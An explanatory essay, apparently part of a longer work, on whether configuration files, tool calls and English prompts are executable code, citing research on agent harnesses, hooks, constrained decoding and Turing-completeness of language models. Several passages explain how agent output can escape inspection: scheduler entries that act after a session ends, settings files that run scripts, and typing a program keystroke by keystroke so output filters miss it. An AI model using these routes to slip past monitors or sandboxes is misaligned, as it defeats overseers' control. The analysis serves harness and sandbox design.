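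Infrastructure descriptions may contain no commands. Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from text files, has its own language for describing what should exist, with variables, functions, conditions and a way to repeat a block for every item in a list. Engineers call this practice "infrastructure as code", and they treat the files much like code. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites earlier studies that found that infrastructure files change along with the source code they configure and show "configuration smells", recurring signs of poor design like those programmers look for in software.

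### Describing a result instead of the steps

The storage rule is declarative, whereas the archive script is *imperative*, meaning that it gives the steps. "Create a server, then create another" is also imperative, and running it twice produces four servers. The declarative version is "There should be two servers." Terraform compares such a description with its record of what exists and makes the necessary changes, so it does nothing if both servers are already there.

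A configuration file can do harm even if it only describes a system and gives no orders. If somebody deletes the ten lines of a Terraform file that describe a database, Terraform will normally destroy the database the next time it applies the file, because the file no longer describes one. As with `mkfs`, the danger depends on what the interpreter is able to do, and Terraform, with an administrator's credentials, can do nearly anything that the cloud provider offers.

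JCL's declarations also came to specify actions, but by accident. *Why is JCL so bad* (Mayfield, 2010) transcribes a talk in which Brooks explains that the designers had allowed themselves only six verbs. Six weren't enough, so actions moved into the cards that supposedly just described a job's data, and those cards came to specify most of what the job did.

Declarative files are easier to inspect than scripts. Terraform works out its changes before making them, so it can print a list of what it would create, alter and destroy, and a person can reject the list. Nobody can get such a list from an arbitrary script without running it. This advantage shrinks if the file also contains commands, which Terraform permits, because the list can show that a command will run but not everything it will do.

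### Files that act later

A model's output usually takes effect within seconds, while the harness waits for the result, but a configuration file can take effect months after it is written. If an agent writes the scheduler entry above and then shuts down, the archive script still runs at two the next morning without a model. An inspector who watched only the agent's shell commands might have seen just a small change to a text file.

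A configuration file can contain only data and still determine which program runs. In the shell that Mashey described, users could keep a one-line file named `.path` that listed folders. Every new shell read the file and searched those folders in order whenever somebody typed a command, so the list determined which program a familiar name would start. Large projects relied on this to share their procedures.

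Coding agents also have configuration files for their own behaviour. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,853 open-source projects that had set up at least one such agent. It found eight kinds of configuration. The most common, present in 90.6% of the projects, was the *context file*, a document in ordinary prose with a name like `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that describes the project and how to work on it. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2025) analysed 328 such files from projects using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found particular emphasis on the architecture that the agent should follow.

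The harness loads a context file into the prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there throughout. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) points out that the agent itself can write the first version, so one model's output may later become part of another model's instructions. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether agents follow these instructions.

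*Hooks* leave less to chance. A hook is an action that the harness takes automatically at a fixed point in its loop, such as after each edit. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code define hooks as shell commands, web requests, prompts for a model or tasks for another agent. They go in a settings file:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{ "type": "command", "command": "./format.sh" }]
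    }]
  }
}
```

With these settings, the harness runs the script `format.sh` every time the model edits or writes a file. A sentence in `AGENTS.md` could ask for the same thing, but then the script would run only if the model followed the instruction. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, says roughly that hooks are not prompting, because the harness runs them whatever the model decides. A hook can also block a tool call, in which case the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try again.

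The hook above is valid JSON, and only the file name in it resembles code. But it runs with the user's own permissions, as Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* explains, and Anthropic tells users that they can change their hooks by editing the settings themselves or asking Claude to do it. A person who approves that edit also approves every later run of the script, even if somebody changes what the script does. For safety purposes, permission to write a settings file can amount to permission to execute code, so a harness that guards its shell tool has to guard these files as well. A sandbox around the shell tool won't cover a program that the scheduler starts overnight, so the sandbox has to keep the agent from writing the scheduler entry.

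### When configuration is only data

Many engineers would say that most configuration is data, because it supplies values to a program that somebody else wrote and tested, and that a font size isn't code just because a machine acts on it. The survey by Galster and colleagues gives this view some support. Apart from context files, few kinds of configuration were common, and hooks appeared in no more than a fifth of the projects for any of the four main tools. Even among *skills*, stored instructions that can come with scripts, 85.5% had no scripts or other extra files. But these figures count files, and one hook may matter more than a hundred pages of coding conventions. Much of the other configuration is English for a model to follow, which isn't data in the way a font size is.

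The objection holds when the program that reads the file fixes in advance everything a value can make it do. A colour setting meets this condition. Someone can examine the editor once, confirm that the setting only affects the colour of a window, and never look at another theme file. Some designers limit what their configuration languages can do for this reason. The objection fails if a value can be a command, as in the scheduler entry, or can name a program to run, as in the hook. Reviewing the program that reads the file isn't enough in these cases, because the behaviour comes from the command or the named program.

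The storage rule for the archive task is on the safe side of this division. It has four fields, the service determines what each one does, and nothing in it can start a program. It would be odd to call the rule code, and even odder to ban an agent from writing it. But if the agent writes 0 instead of 30, the rule will move every report in the folder to the archive by morning. If the rule deletes files instead of moving them, the same mistake will delete every report.

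## Are structured tool calls code?

A tool call has a few named fields, much like the storage rule. But a storage service only applies its rule, whereas an agent reads the result of each call and then makes another. A single call is easy to tell from a program, but a long run of calls is harder to distinguish because it can do what a program does, even though no program appears in the agent's output.

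### From schema to effect

Whoever builds an agent has to describe each tool to the model. For the `move_file` tool in the archive task, the description might be:

```json
{
  "name": "move_file",
  "description": "Move one file into a folder. Fails if the file does not exist.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file": {"type": "string"},
      "to": {"type": "string", "enum": ["archive/", "trash/"]}
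    },
    "required": ["file", "to"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `input_schema` part is a *schema*, which specifies the arguments a call may have. This one requires a file name, which can be any text, and a destination, which must be one of two folders. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's software puts these descriptions into the prompt, and that a detailed plain-language description does the most to make a model use a tool well. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code that moves the file.

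The model then writes a call like those in the first section, one token at a time, and can get it wrong. If a booking tool needs a whole number of passengers, for example, the model might write `"two"` instead of `2`, a case that Anthropic's *Strict tool use* uses to introduce *constrained decoding*. Before choosing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

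p(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which software turns the schema into a finite-state machine that tracks the current position in the JSON and which tokens may come next. The software then sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so those tokens have a probability of exactly zero. Once the model has written `"to": "`, it can only continue with `archive/` or `trash/`.

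Constrained decoding is an output ban that a computer can enforce perfectly, but it applies only to form. It can't check whether the file exists or stop the model from choosing `trash/` by mistake. It can also forbid too much. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a list of permitted tool names restricts the possible answers, and that the one most likely to be left out is "no tool". An agent whose only tool reports the weather may then look up the weather in response to a legal question. Conversely, if the grammar describes only the final answer, the model may be unable to call any tool.

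When the call is complete, the harness checks that the tool exists, that the arguments fit, and that the user has permitted the action. Then it *dispatches* the call, which means finding the right function and running it. The core of a dispatcher can be two lines of Python:

```python
tools = {"list_files": list_files, "move_file": move_file}
result = tools[call["name"]](**call["arguments"])
```

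The first line is a table of functions that a programmer wrote. The second finds the function with the requested name and passes it the arguments. The result, such as `moved` or an error message, then goes back into the prompt.

### A function and its arguments

A tool call is a function applied to fixed values, like *f*(2, 3). Its text contains no loops or conditions. If the archive already contains a file with the same name, the code of `move_file`, which existed before the model wrote the call, determines what happens. The call passes two of the four tests for a program, purpose and execution. It fails the test of form because JSON is a notation for data, and it also fails the test of power.

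Researchers who study agents often draw the same line between programs and tool calls. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, counts something as a program if it is executable and has a structure that someone can edit without the model that made it. The survey excludes tool calls because each is a single decision that takes effect immediately. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool to a system call, a single request that a program makes to the operating system.

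Whether the exclusion holds depends on the tool. Codex's shell tool takes a command as its argument, and the example tool `query_database` in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* takes a string of SQL. Constrained decoding doesn't rule out code if the schema requires only a string, because every program is a string.

### Three files, two ways

Suppose it is 1 June and the reports folder contains three files: `sales-march.pdf` (62 days old), `sales-april.pdf` (32 days old) and `sales-may.pdf` (one day old).

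If the agent uses the Python script from the first section, the model writes it once. The `if` condition is true for March and April and false for May, so the runtime moves two files and stops.

Now suppose the agent has only `move_file` and a simple `list_files` that returns names and ages. In shortened notation, the run looks like this:

| Pass | What is new in the prompt | What the model writes |
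|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | `list_files("reports")` |
| 2 | March 62 days, April 32 days, May 1 day | `move_file("reports/sales-march.pdf", "archive/")` |
| 3 | `moved` | `move_file("reports/sales-april.pdf", "archive/")` |
| 4 | `moved` | "I have archived two reports." |

The folders end up the same. The script contains `for` and `if`, but the calls contain neither, although the agent also repeated an action and also distinguished old files from new ones. The repetition comes from the harness, which runs the model again after every result. The choices come from the model. In the fourth pass it could have moved the May report, but it wrote a message to the user instead. An inspector who reads the three calls will find no mention of 30 days, because the control flow is in the model and not in its output. (The model may also write down its reasoning, but the harness doesn't execute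 that.)

If the archive already contains a `sales-april.pdf`, the Python script stops with an error because nobody wrote an instruction for that case. The agent can read the same error and then rename the file, skip it or ask the user. But every decision takes another pass through the model. With 3,000 old reports, the model has to choose correctly 3,000 times, whereas the script applies the same comparison to every file. The model could save time by writing several calls in one response, but it would still have to write out each one.

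### Any computation, one step at a time

The archive task is simple, so it doesn't show how far an agent can get without writing a loop. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a language model with an external memory can carry out any computation in this way. A model that reads a limited amount of text, and always responds to the same text in the same way, is by itself only a finite-state machine, with the same limits as a textbook regular expression. Schuurmans connected such a model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a dictionary that stores values under names, and used the model as the processor of a computer. The computer repeats four steps:

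1. The software fetches the prompt stored under the name `op` and fills in any values that the prompt refers to.
2. The model responds to the prompt.
3. The software finds the assignments in the response, such as `i+=1`, and updates the memory. One assignment puts the next prompt into `op`.
4. If `op` now contains the word `halt`, the computer stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

Schuurmans programmed this computer to imitate a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, using one prompt for each state and a shared set of examples. In state A, for instance, the Turing machine moves one square to the right whatever it reads. If it reads 0, it leaves the 0 and goes to state B, and if it reads 1, it leaves the 1 and stays in state A. The prompt for state A gives the first result as the default, followed by a line that replaces it with the second result if the symbol is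 1. The software inserts the actual symbol, and the model has to work out which result applies. For a 0, it responds:

```
op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1
```

Here `i` is the machine's position on the tape. The response makes B's prompt the next instruction, writes 0 on the current square and moves one square to the right.

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, so there are 29 cases. Schuurmans tried all 29, and the model gave the right response every time. Every longer computation is a sequence of these cases, so the check proves that the simulation is exact for computations of any length.

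The proof needs unlimited memory and a model that always chooses the most probable token, so that its response to a given prompt never varies. Agents usually have some randomness, and if one step in 1,000 goes wrong, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%. Schuurmans limited the surrounding software to what a finite-state machine can do, so that the computing power couldn't come from there. Some other models failed, and even the one that worked did not respond reliably to "if, then, else", so the prompts use only "if, then". A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), showed that a model can do without the external memory if it can keep extending its own output.

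Each of the 29 responses is just a few assignments, with no loop or condition. A filter that checked one output at a time for loops and conditions would let them all through, although together they can run any program. Schuurmans' proof therefore shows that a rule against loops in the output puts no theoretical limit on what an agent can compute, if the agent can read and write files and keep going. The practical limit is speed, since a million-step computation would take a million passes through the model, while a laptop can do a million simple steps in about a thousandth of a second. The proof doesn't show how well an agent will come up with its own steps. In Schuurmans' system, a person wrote the conditions into the prompts and the model only applies them, whereas an agent doing the archive task starts from one English sentence and has to supply the steps itself.

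### Does code work better than calls?

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known comparison of code with structured tool calls, though it is now dated. It tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools. Each model had up to ten turns and acted by writing Python (an approach the paper called CodeAct), JSON or text in a fixed format. Python had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. GPT-4, the strongest at the time, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns with Python. Wang and colleagues gave two reasons: models see a great deal of code in training, and one piece of code can store results and pass them from tool to tool. They tested the first reason separately, with tasks that needed only one call. Python matched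 or beat the other formats on these tasks for most models, but the gains were larger on the complex tasks.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the newest from July 2026. The models had to make the correct calls for 309 requests from a standard benchmark. In one condition they wrote JSON calls, and in the other a Python script that called the same tools as functions. Three smaller tests used chains of 2 to 20 calls in which each call depended on the previous one, batches of 7 to 48 independent calls, and requests with irrelevant tool descriptions added to bring the total in the prompt to 128.

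Patel and colleagues emphasize that scripts did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models on the main benchmark. But the average over all 14 was slightly higher for JSON, because scripts did very badly with the other three: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. These models often wrote the characters `\n` where a script needs an actual line break, so Python rejected any script longer than a line. The averages, which follow from the paper's results for each model, are these:

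| Test | JSON, all 14 | Scripts, all 14 | JSON, without those three | Scripts, without those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 78.6% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| Chains of calls | 87.9% | 85.3% | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| Independent calls | 96.0% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Only relevant descriptions | 83.6% | 72.6% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| 128 descriptions | 81.3% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 79.5% |

Leaving out the models that failed makes scripts look better than they were, but it separates a formatting mistake from the question of which method suits the work. Among the other 11 models, scripts have a modest advantage on the main benchmark, a smaller one on chains and independent calls, and none in the last test. Patel and colleagues stress that the extra descriptions lowered the JSON score and raised the script score, but scripts had started much lower and still finished slightly behind.

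Scripts do best on long jobs. In chains of 12 or more calls, they were 18.8 percentage points more accurate than JSON, but short chains showed no such effect. Scripts also took roughly half as long on chains for 13 of the 14 models. When calls are independent, JSON can fail suddenly as their number grows. Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required calls in batches of up to 70, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With a script, it could use a loop instead of writing out every call, and its accuracy was still perfect at 100. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 calls in JSON, so this limit isn't inherent in the format.

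The experiment's tools were stand-ins that only returned their own arguments, which limits what it can show about control flow. One task asked for the circumference of a circle and then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. The script called the circumference tool, which returned the radius, so the model also had to include the circumference formula in the script. The test therefore measures how accurately models write calls, but not how well they respond to unexpected results, where choosing one call at a time should help most.

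Anthropic offers a mixture of the two methods with real tools. The model writes a Python script that calls the tools as functions. At each call the script pauses, the customer's software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the script, not to the model. To check the expenses of 20 employees, the model needs one script instead of 20 rounds, and it reads only the names of those who overspent. On a benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that this reduced the input the customer pays for by about 38% without changing accuracy. On another benchmark, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. A script can't save a pass through the model if the model has to judge the last result before the next step.

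Coding agents seem to lose little when limited to a shell or to a tool for running code. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex under each restriction and with all their tools. Patel and colleagues report that limiting the agents to code changed the share of tasks they completed by less than three percentage points. But the agents could still write programs under both restrictions, so the experiment doesn't show how a ban on code would affect them. The tool-calling results are more informative about that. A ban that left agents with their other tools would hardly affect short jobs, but it would make long, repetitive ones slower and less reliable.

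### What is left after the run

Li and colleagues describe a range of ways in which roboticists have used models to direct robots. At one end is SayCan, a 2022 system in which the model chooses one skill at a time from a fixed menu. SayCan rates each skill by how well it fits the instruction and how likely the robot is to succeed at it from its current position, and the robot performs the highest-rated one. At the other end is Code as Policies, in which the model writes a Python program that processes the camera images, does the geometry and moves the arm. On long tasks with unfamiliar instructions, these programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in natural language. Tool calls are close to the SayCan end, since the model makes one structured request per turn and sees the result before making the next.

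The same model can also control a robot better when it can send several commands at once. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports a test by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model had to stand three bottles upright with robot arms. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls. It succeeded in all 10 with new controls that let it send multiple commands in one response, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. But the new controls also let the model change the arms' speed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from sending commands together.

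For Li and colleagues, the important difference is that a program can outlast the *episode*, a single attempt at a task. Someone can run it again from a different starting position, compare it with an earlier version, or correct one faulty routine and keep the rest. A record of tool calls also lasts, but it contains only choices the model has already made, whereas a program specifies in advance when to branch and what to repeat.

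When the archive task is repeated on 1 July, the May report is 31 days old. Running the script again moves it to the archive, but replaying June's tool calls doesn't, because they name the March and April reports, which are no longer in the folder. The agent could archive the May report with new calls if the model is still available to choose them, whereas a scheduler can run the script without a model.

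Persistence also affects when someone can inspect the work. A person can read the whole script before it moves any files. With tool calls, an inspector sees the exact file and folder in each call but can't see the next call, because the model hasn't chosen it yet. Anthropic's mixed method keeps some of this call-by-call visibility, since the customer's software still receives every call the script makes and can refuse it.

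The line between tool calls and code isn't perfectly sharp, because software can turn a record of actions into a reusable program. Spreadsheet macro recorders have long done this. The recorded program has no branches, so it repeats the same steps without any judgement. Saved procedures can also make agents perform worse. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which stored skills that people had selected raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the agents had written for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

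### Mouse and keyboard

Agents that click and type, as in one of the seven versions of the archive task, work from screenshots and can use almost any program a person can use. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) gives a typical list of actions: moving the mouse, several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing a string, pressing keys or key combinations, waiting, and ending the task. Each action is a small tool call, with coordinates or text as its arguments.

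Such agents used to be poor at this. In the original study of OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). Agents have since improved enough that researchers have made a harder version, OSWorld 2.0. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, scored 72.6% on the part that needs no internet connection, taking about 40 minutes per task. Code still helps when it is available. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that works only through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and reports that adding a shell could substantially reduce the number of steps it needed.

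An agent with a keyboard can write and run a program without a shell tool. It can open a text editor, type the archive script, save it as `archive.py`, open a terminal and type `python3 archive.py`. If it types the script as one string, a filter on its output can recognize the Python. But if it presses the keys one at a time, the script takes about 210 actions, each containing at most one character of code. An inspector would then have to look at the text in the editor to recognize the program. Removing the keyboard might not prevent this, because most operating systems can display one on the screen. The agent can then click on the letters, and its output consists entirely of coordinates.

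## Can plain-language instructions be executable?

In two of the seven versions of the archive task, the agent uses no formal notation. It writes one English sentence asking for every report older than 30 days to be archived each night, and sends it to another model or to a clerk. Programmers used to turn sentences like this into software, so the sentence was a specification and the software was the program. A model can now write that software or move the files itself.

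### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that programming in English was a bad idea. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he described people who blamed computers for obeying instructions with obvious mistakes, and who hoped for more sensible machines that would reject such instructions. One proposal was to let people give instructions in their native language, which would shift work from the person to the machine.

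Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating is also work, and a badly chosen way of communicating can mean more work for both the person and the machine. Formal notation saves effort because a text only has to obey a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense. High-level programming languages had already turned many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers. In English, it is easy to write nonsense that nobody notices. Dijkstra's historical example was mathematics. In Dijkstra's account, it stalled in ancient Greece because it remained verbal and pictorial, and it needed the symbols of people like Descartes and Leibniz to advance.

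Dijkstra guessed that if English had been the only way to use computers from the start, computer scientists would have spent perhaps a few thousand years working towards a well-defined formal system. He thought machines that people could program in their native languages would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

This argument is about effort and mistakes, and it doesn't imply that a machine can't execute English. Machines that can were indeed difficult to make, but they now exist. The change came from *instruction tuning*, extra training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) credits it with making programming in natural language feasible and widespread. Suber's 1988 remark that no machine could use English as software is therefore out of date. Dijkstra's prediction that such machines would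 be hard to use has held up better.

### One network, any computation

Moving old reports takes very little computing power, so success at office chores doesn't show how much a prompt can express. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that in theory there is no limit. They studied the *Transformer*, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, and showed that a single Transformer of fixed size can compute anything that a computer can, if someone gives it the right prompt. In symbols, there is a Transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a prompt π with

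readout(generate(π · tokenize(*x*))) = φ(*x*)

for every input *x* on which φ is defined. Here `tokenize` turns the input into tokens, the dot joins them to the prompt, `generate` is everything Γ writes until it stops, and `readout` picks out the answer. Γ is the same for every function, and the prompt is the same for every input, however long. This is Turing's universal machine again, with the prompt as the description on the tape.

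Qiu and colleagues rule out some easy explanations. Γ can't simply store the functions, because it is finite and there are infinitely many of them. The tokenizer and the readout can't be computing the functions either, because they take time proportional only to the length of the input and the answer, and many functions take far longer to compute.

To construct Γ, they first invented a small programming language for a machine with two tapes. An instruction can move one square left or right on either tape, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the current square holds a particular symbol, or halt. For example, this program adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s, starting from the first:

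```
AR   A?-@   A1   #
```

`AR` moves one square to the right on tape A. `A?` checks whether that square holds a 1, and if so, `-@` sends the machine back one instruction. (Two minus signs would send it back two.) Otherwise the machine continues to `A1`, which writes a 1, and then to `#`, which halts it.

Γ has no tapes. It writes down each step of the program as it goes, and works out from this record which instruction comes next and what the tapes would contain. If the row starts with two 1s, the record is:

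```
AR   =-@   AR   /   A1   #
```

The `=` records a jump, and the `/` records that the condition for a jump wasn't met. Such a record is a *chain of thought*, text that a model writes while working toward its answer. It is essential here because without one, a Transformer can't even tell whether a long input has an odd or even number of 1s.

Qiu and colleagues then worked out the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it does with its input, so that it would produce exactly these records. Networks of this kind contain a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. If *u* and *v* are each 0 or 1, max(*u* + *v* − 1, 0) is 1 only when both are 1, so this component can act as a logical "and". Other components compare numbers or search the record. A computation that takes a Turing machine *t* steps takes Γ at most on the order of *t* log *t* steps, a small slowdown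 for using one network for everything.

The tokenizer writes even the input as a record of the steps an imaginary program would have taken to put it on the tape. Γ therefore reads its program, its data and its own earlier work as one string, in an alphabet of 23 tokens.

### What the theorem leaves open

The prompts in this proof are programs in a formal language, not English, and would pass the test of form as easily as a Python script. The theorem shows that a Transformer can be an interpreter, but not that it can interpret ordinary sentences. Unlike real models, Γ also didn't learn its weights from data. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes an attempt to reach a similar goal by training a network to execute a small language called MicroPy. The researchers tested the network on programs it hadn't seen in training, but only within a window of 4,096 tokens,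 so they don't claim that it would be correct at every length.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, numbers whose precision grows with the length of the input and the computation, and a simplified form of *attention*, the mechanism by which a Transformer uses information from earlier tokens. A real model stores its numbers at a fixed precision and has a *context window*, a maximum length of text it can process at once. *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) argues that a proof in which the precision or the window grows describes a family of ever larger models, and so can't show that any single deployed model is Turing-complete.

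For a deployed model, they say, the answer depends on how the surrounding software chooses the model's input. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. A system that manages its text only in this way has a fixed amount of memory, so it is no more powerful than a regular expression. Software that keeps the whole text, feeds it to the model in pieces and appends the model's output can provide memory proportional to the length of the input. If the software can also run Python, the system is Turing-complete regardless of the model. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that Transformers with limited precision are not Turing-complete, but that agents built from them, with added modules for execution and memory, are. The same plain-language instruction can thus be given to a very limited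 computer or a universal one, depending on the surrounding software.

### A commercial model as the interpreter

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini avoided hand-built weights by testing a model that Google had already released, gemini-1.5-pro-001. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* describes how they did without the external dictionary of Schuurmans' 2023 experiment and used a growing string of text as the memory. They relied on an old model of computation called a *Lag system*. Theirs repeats four steps:

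1. Look at the first two symbols of the string.
2. Find the rule for that pair.
3. Add the one or two symbols that the rule specifies to the end of the string.
4. Delete the first symbol.

They translated the universal Turing machine from the 2023 experiment into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. The prompt contained every rule, and simple software gave the model one pair of symbols at a time. They tried all 2,027 pairs, and the model applied the right rule every time. As before, checking every case proves the result only if the model's responses never vary, so they turned off random sampling and fixed the other sources of randomness.

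This computer is too slow to be practical. If the string has *n* symbols, moving one square left on the simulated tape takes 2*n* passes through the model, but moving one square right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. With 100 symbols, that is 200 passes to move left and 980,400 to move right.

Like Qiu and colleagues' prompts, the prompt here is mainly a table of rules. Universality is also easy to achieve. The same paper proves that a far simpler predictor, which just looks up the last few symbols in a table, could run any computation in this way. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) got the same result with Meta's Llama 4, and then with untrained networks that had random weights. They trained only a codebook, which assigned each symbol of the Lag system an input that the network happened to process correctly. Above a certain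 size, the random networks applied every rule.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a language model gets its *programmability* from training, but not its computing power. Programmability means that people can easily find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. An untrained network could in principle run the archive script, but it would produce gibberish if asked in English to archive the reports. Turing-completeness therefore doesn't explain why English is executable, and the practical evidence about trained models is more useful.

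### Prompts as source code

Some developers already treat prompts as part of their software. Liang and colleagues, who interviewed 20 of them, start from an existing definition of a program as a set of specifications that a computing device can execute and that may take variable inputs. They call a prompt a program if it accepts variable inputs and a model carries it out inside a piece of software. For example, a video-meeting service might send a model a meeting transcript and a participant's name, along with fixed instructions to list that person's tasks and deadlines. A single request to ChatGPT to explain an error message doesn't count, because it has no variable inputs and nobody will run it again.

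The nightly archive sentence would qualify if software sent it to a model every night with the current list of files, but "move the March sales report to the archive" would not. The original definition is looser because it allows inputs but doesn't require them. The command `mkfs.ext4 /dev/sdb` also does one fixed job but is still a shell program. Reuse is a sensible criterion for studying how developers maintain prompts, but it doesn't determine whether a text will have an effect when it arrives.

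The interviews support Dijkstra's view that such machines would be hard to use. Programmers normally try to understand their code, whereas these developers had to learn how a model would respond to a prompt, mostly by trial and error. Even those who had written dozens of prompts couldn't reliably predict the response. Small changes in wording mattered, developers had to spell out assumptions they would normally leave unstated, and when the output was wrong, they struggled to tell which part of the prompt was responsible. But the interviews date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be easier to work with.

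Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, made prompts part of the code in a more literal sense. With their system, Nightjar, a programmer can put English instructions in the middle of a Python program, and those instructions can read and change the program's variables. One of their examples answers questions about which research papers cite which. In simplified form:

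```python
while True:
    query = input("Q: ")
    """prompt
    Update <graph> to answer <query> and save a <:response>.
    Break if the user wants to stop.
    """
    print(response)
```

A user can type "Update the graph so paper 5 cites 14" and the model changes the stored data. If the user types "Exit, please", the model ends the loop. It does both by sending requests to Nightjar, which carries them out. A request might be to look up a variable or to jump to the point after the loop.

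An ordinary Python runtime treats the text between the triple quotation marks as a string that does nothing. The program would stop with an error at `print(response)`, because only the English gives `response` a value. The loop's only intended exit is also in the English. Anyone who read only the Python would therefore misunderstand the control flow, as would someone who read an agent's tool calls without considering the model that chose them.

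Cheng and colleagues compared Nightjar with programs whose connecting code they had written by hand. Nightjar's accuracy was 4 to 19% higher, and its programs were 39.6% shorter on average. They took 0.4 to 4.3 times as long to run as the handwritten versions. In the citation example, Nightjar passed 83% of the tests and took 77 seconds, while the handwritten version passed 33% and took 31 seconds. The handwritten version required the model to write out the whole updated graph, which gave it many chances to make a mistake, whereas Nightjar let it change a single entry. Some of the gain came from this better way of editing data, which a programmer could also have implemented by hand.

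### Skills and the models that skip steps

A model reads a skill's text each time an agent uses the skill, whereas a program generated from an English description can run without the description. In *Skillware*, Fan and Lan (2026) describe skills as natural-language source that remains present at execution. They want developers to manage skills as software, with versions, dependencies and a way to undo changes, and their evidence includes 138,133 different skill files from public repositories. They don't call English a programming language, because it lacks the grammar, fixed meanings and predictability of one. They also separate a skill's text from what happens when an agent uses it, which depends on the model, tools, permissions and task. Describing good behaviour in a skill file is therefore no evidence that an agent will behave that way.

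*Formal Skill* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in an ordinary skill as only soft suggestions. A skill for fixing software might require the agent to reproduce a fault before changing any code and to test the change before finishing. If these rules exist only as prose, the harness can't hide the editing tool until the agent has reproduced the fault, or reject a final answer that comes without a test. Zhang and colleagues move such rules into code that runs before and after each of the model's decisions. Their agent used about 48% fewer tokens per task than the average of five others, but its average score ranked third of the six.

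*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models follow skills. It tested agents on 11 public skills for work in which the procedure matters, such as complying with regulations, with three tasks per skill and three attempts per task. One skill covers software that handles patient data. Before sending such data to an outside company, the agent must check that the company has signed a contract required by US health-privacy law. A model has to judge whether a text contains patient data, but ordinary code can guarantee that the contract check always happens before the data is sent.

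The SIGIL compiler makes this separation automatically. A model extracts the skill's requirements, notes which sentence each one comes from, and looks for any it has missed. It then expresses the procedure in 13 basic operations, including choosing between alternatives, calling a tool, branching, repeating and delegating. After some checks, ordinary software translates the result into a program by fixed rules. When this program runs, it calls a model only for the steps that need judgement.

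Agents that read the original skills satisfied between 26.2% and 54.0% of the applicable requirements on average, depending on the model. The four models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model, to Claude Opus 5. All four reached 100% when Claude Opus 5 had compiled the skills, and their averages were between 96.4% and 100% when either of two other models had compiled them. Improving the English helped much less. An automatic method that rewrote the instructions over 45 trials raised GPT-4o's score from 32.6% to 37.2%.

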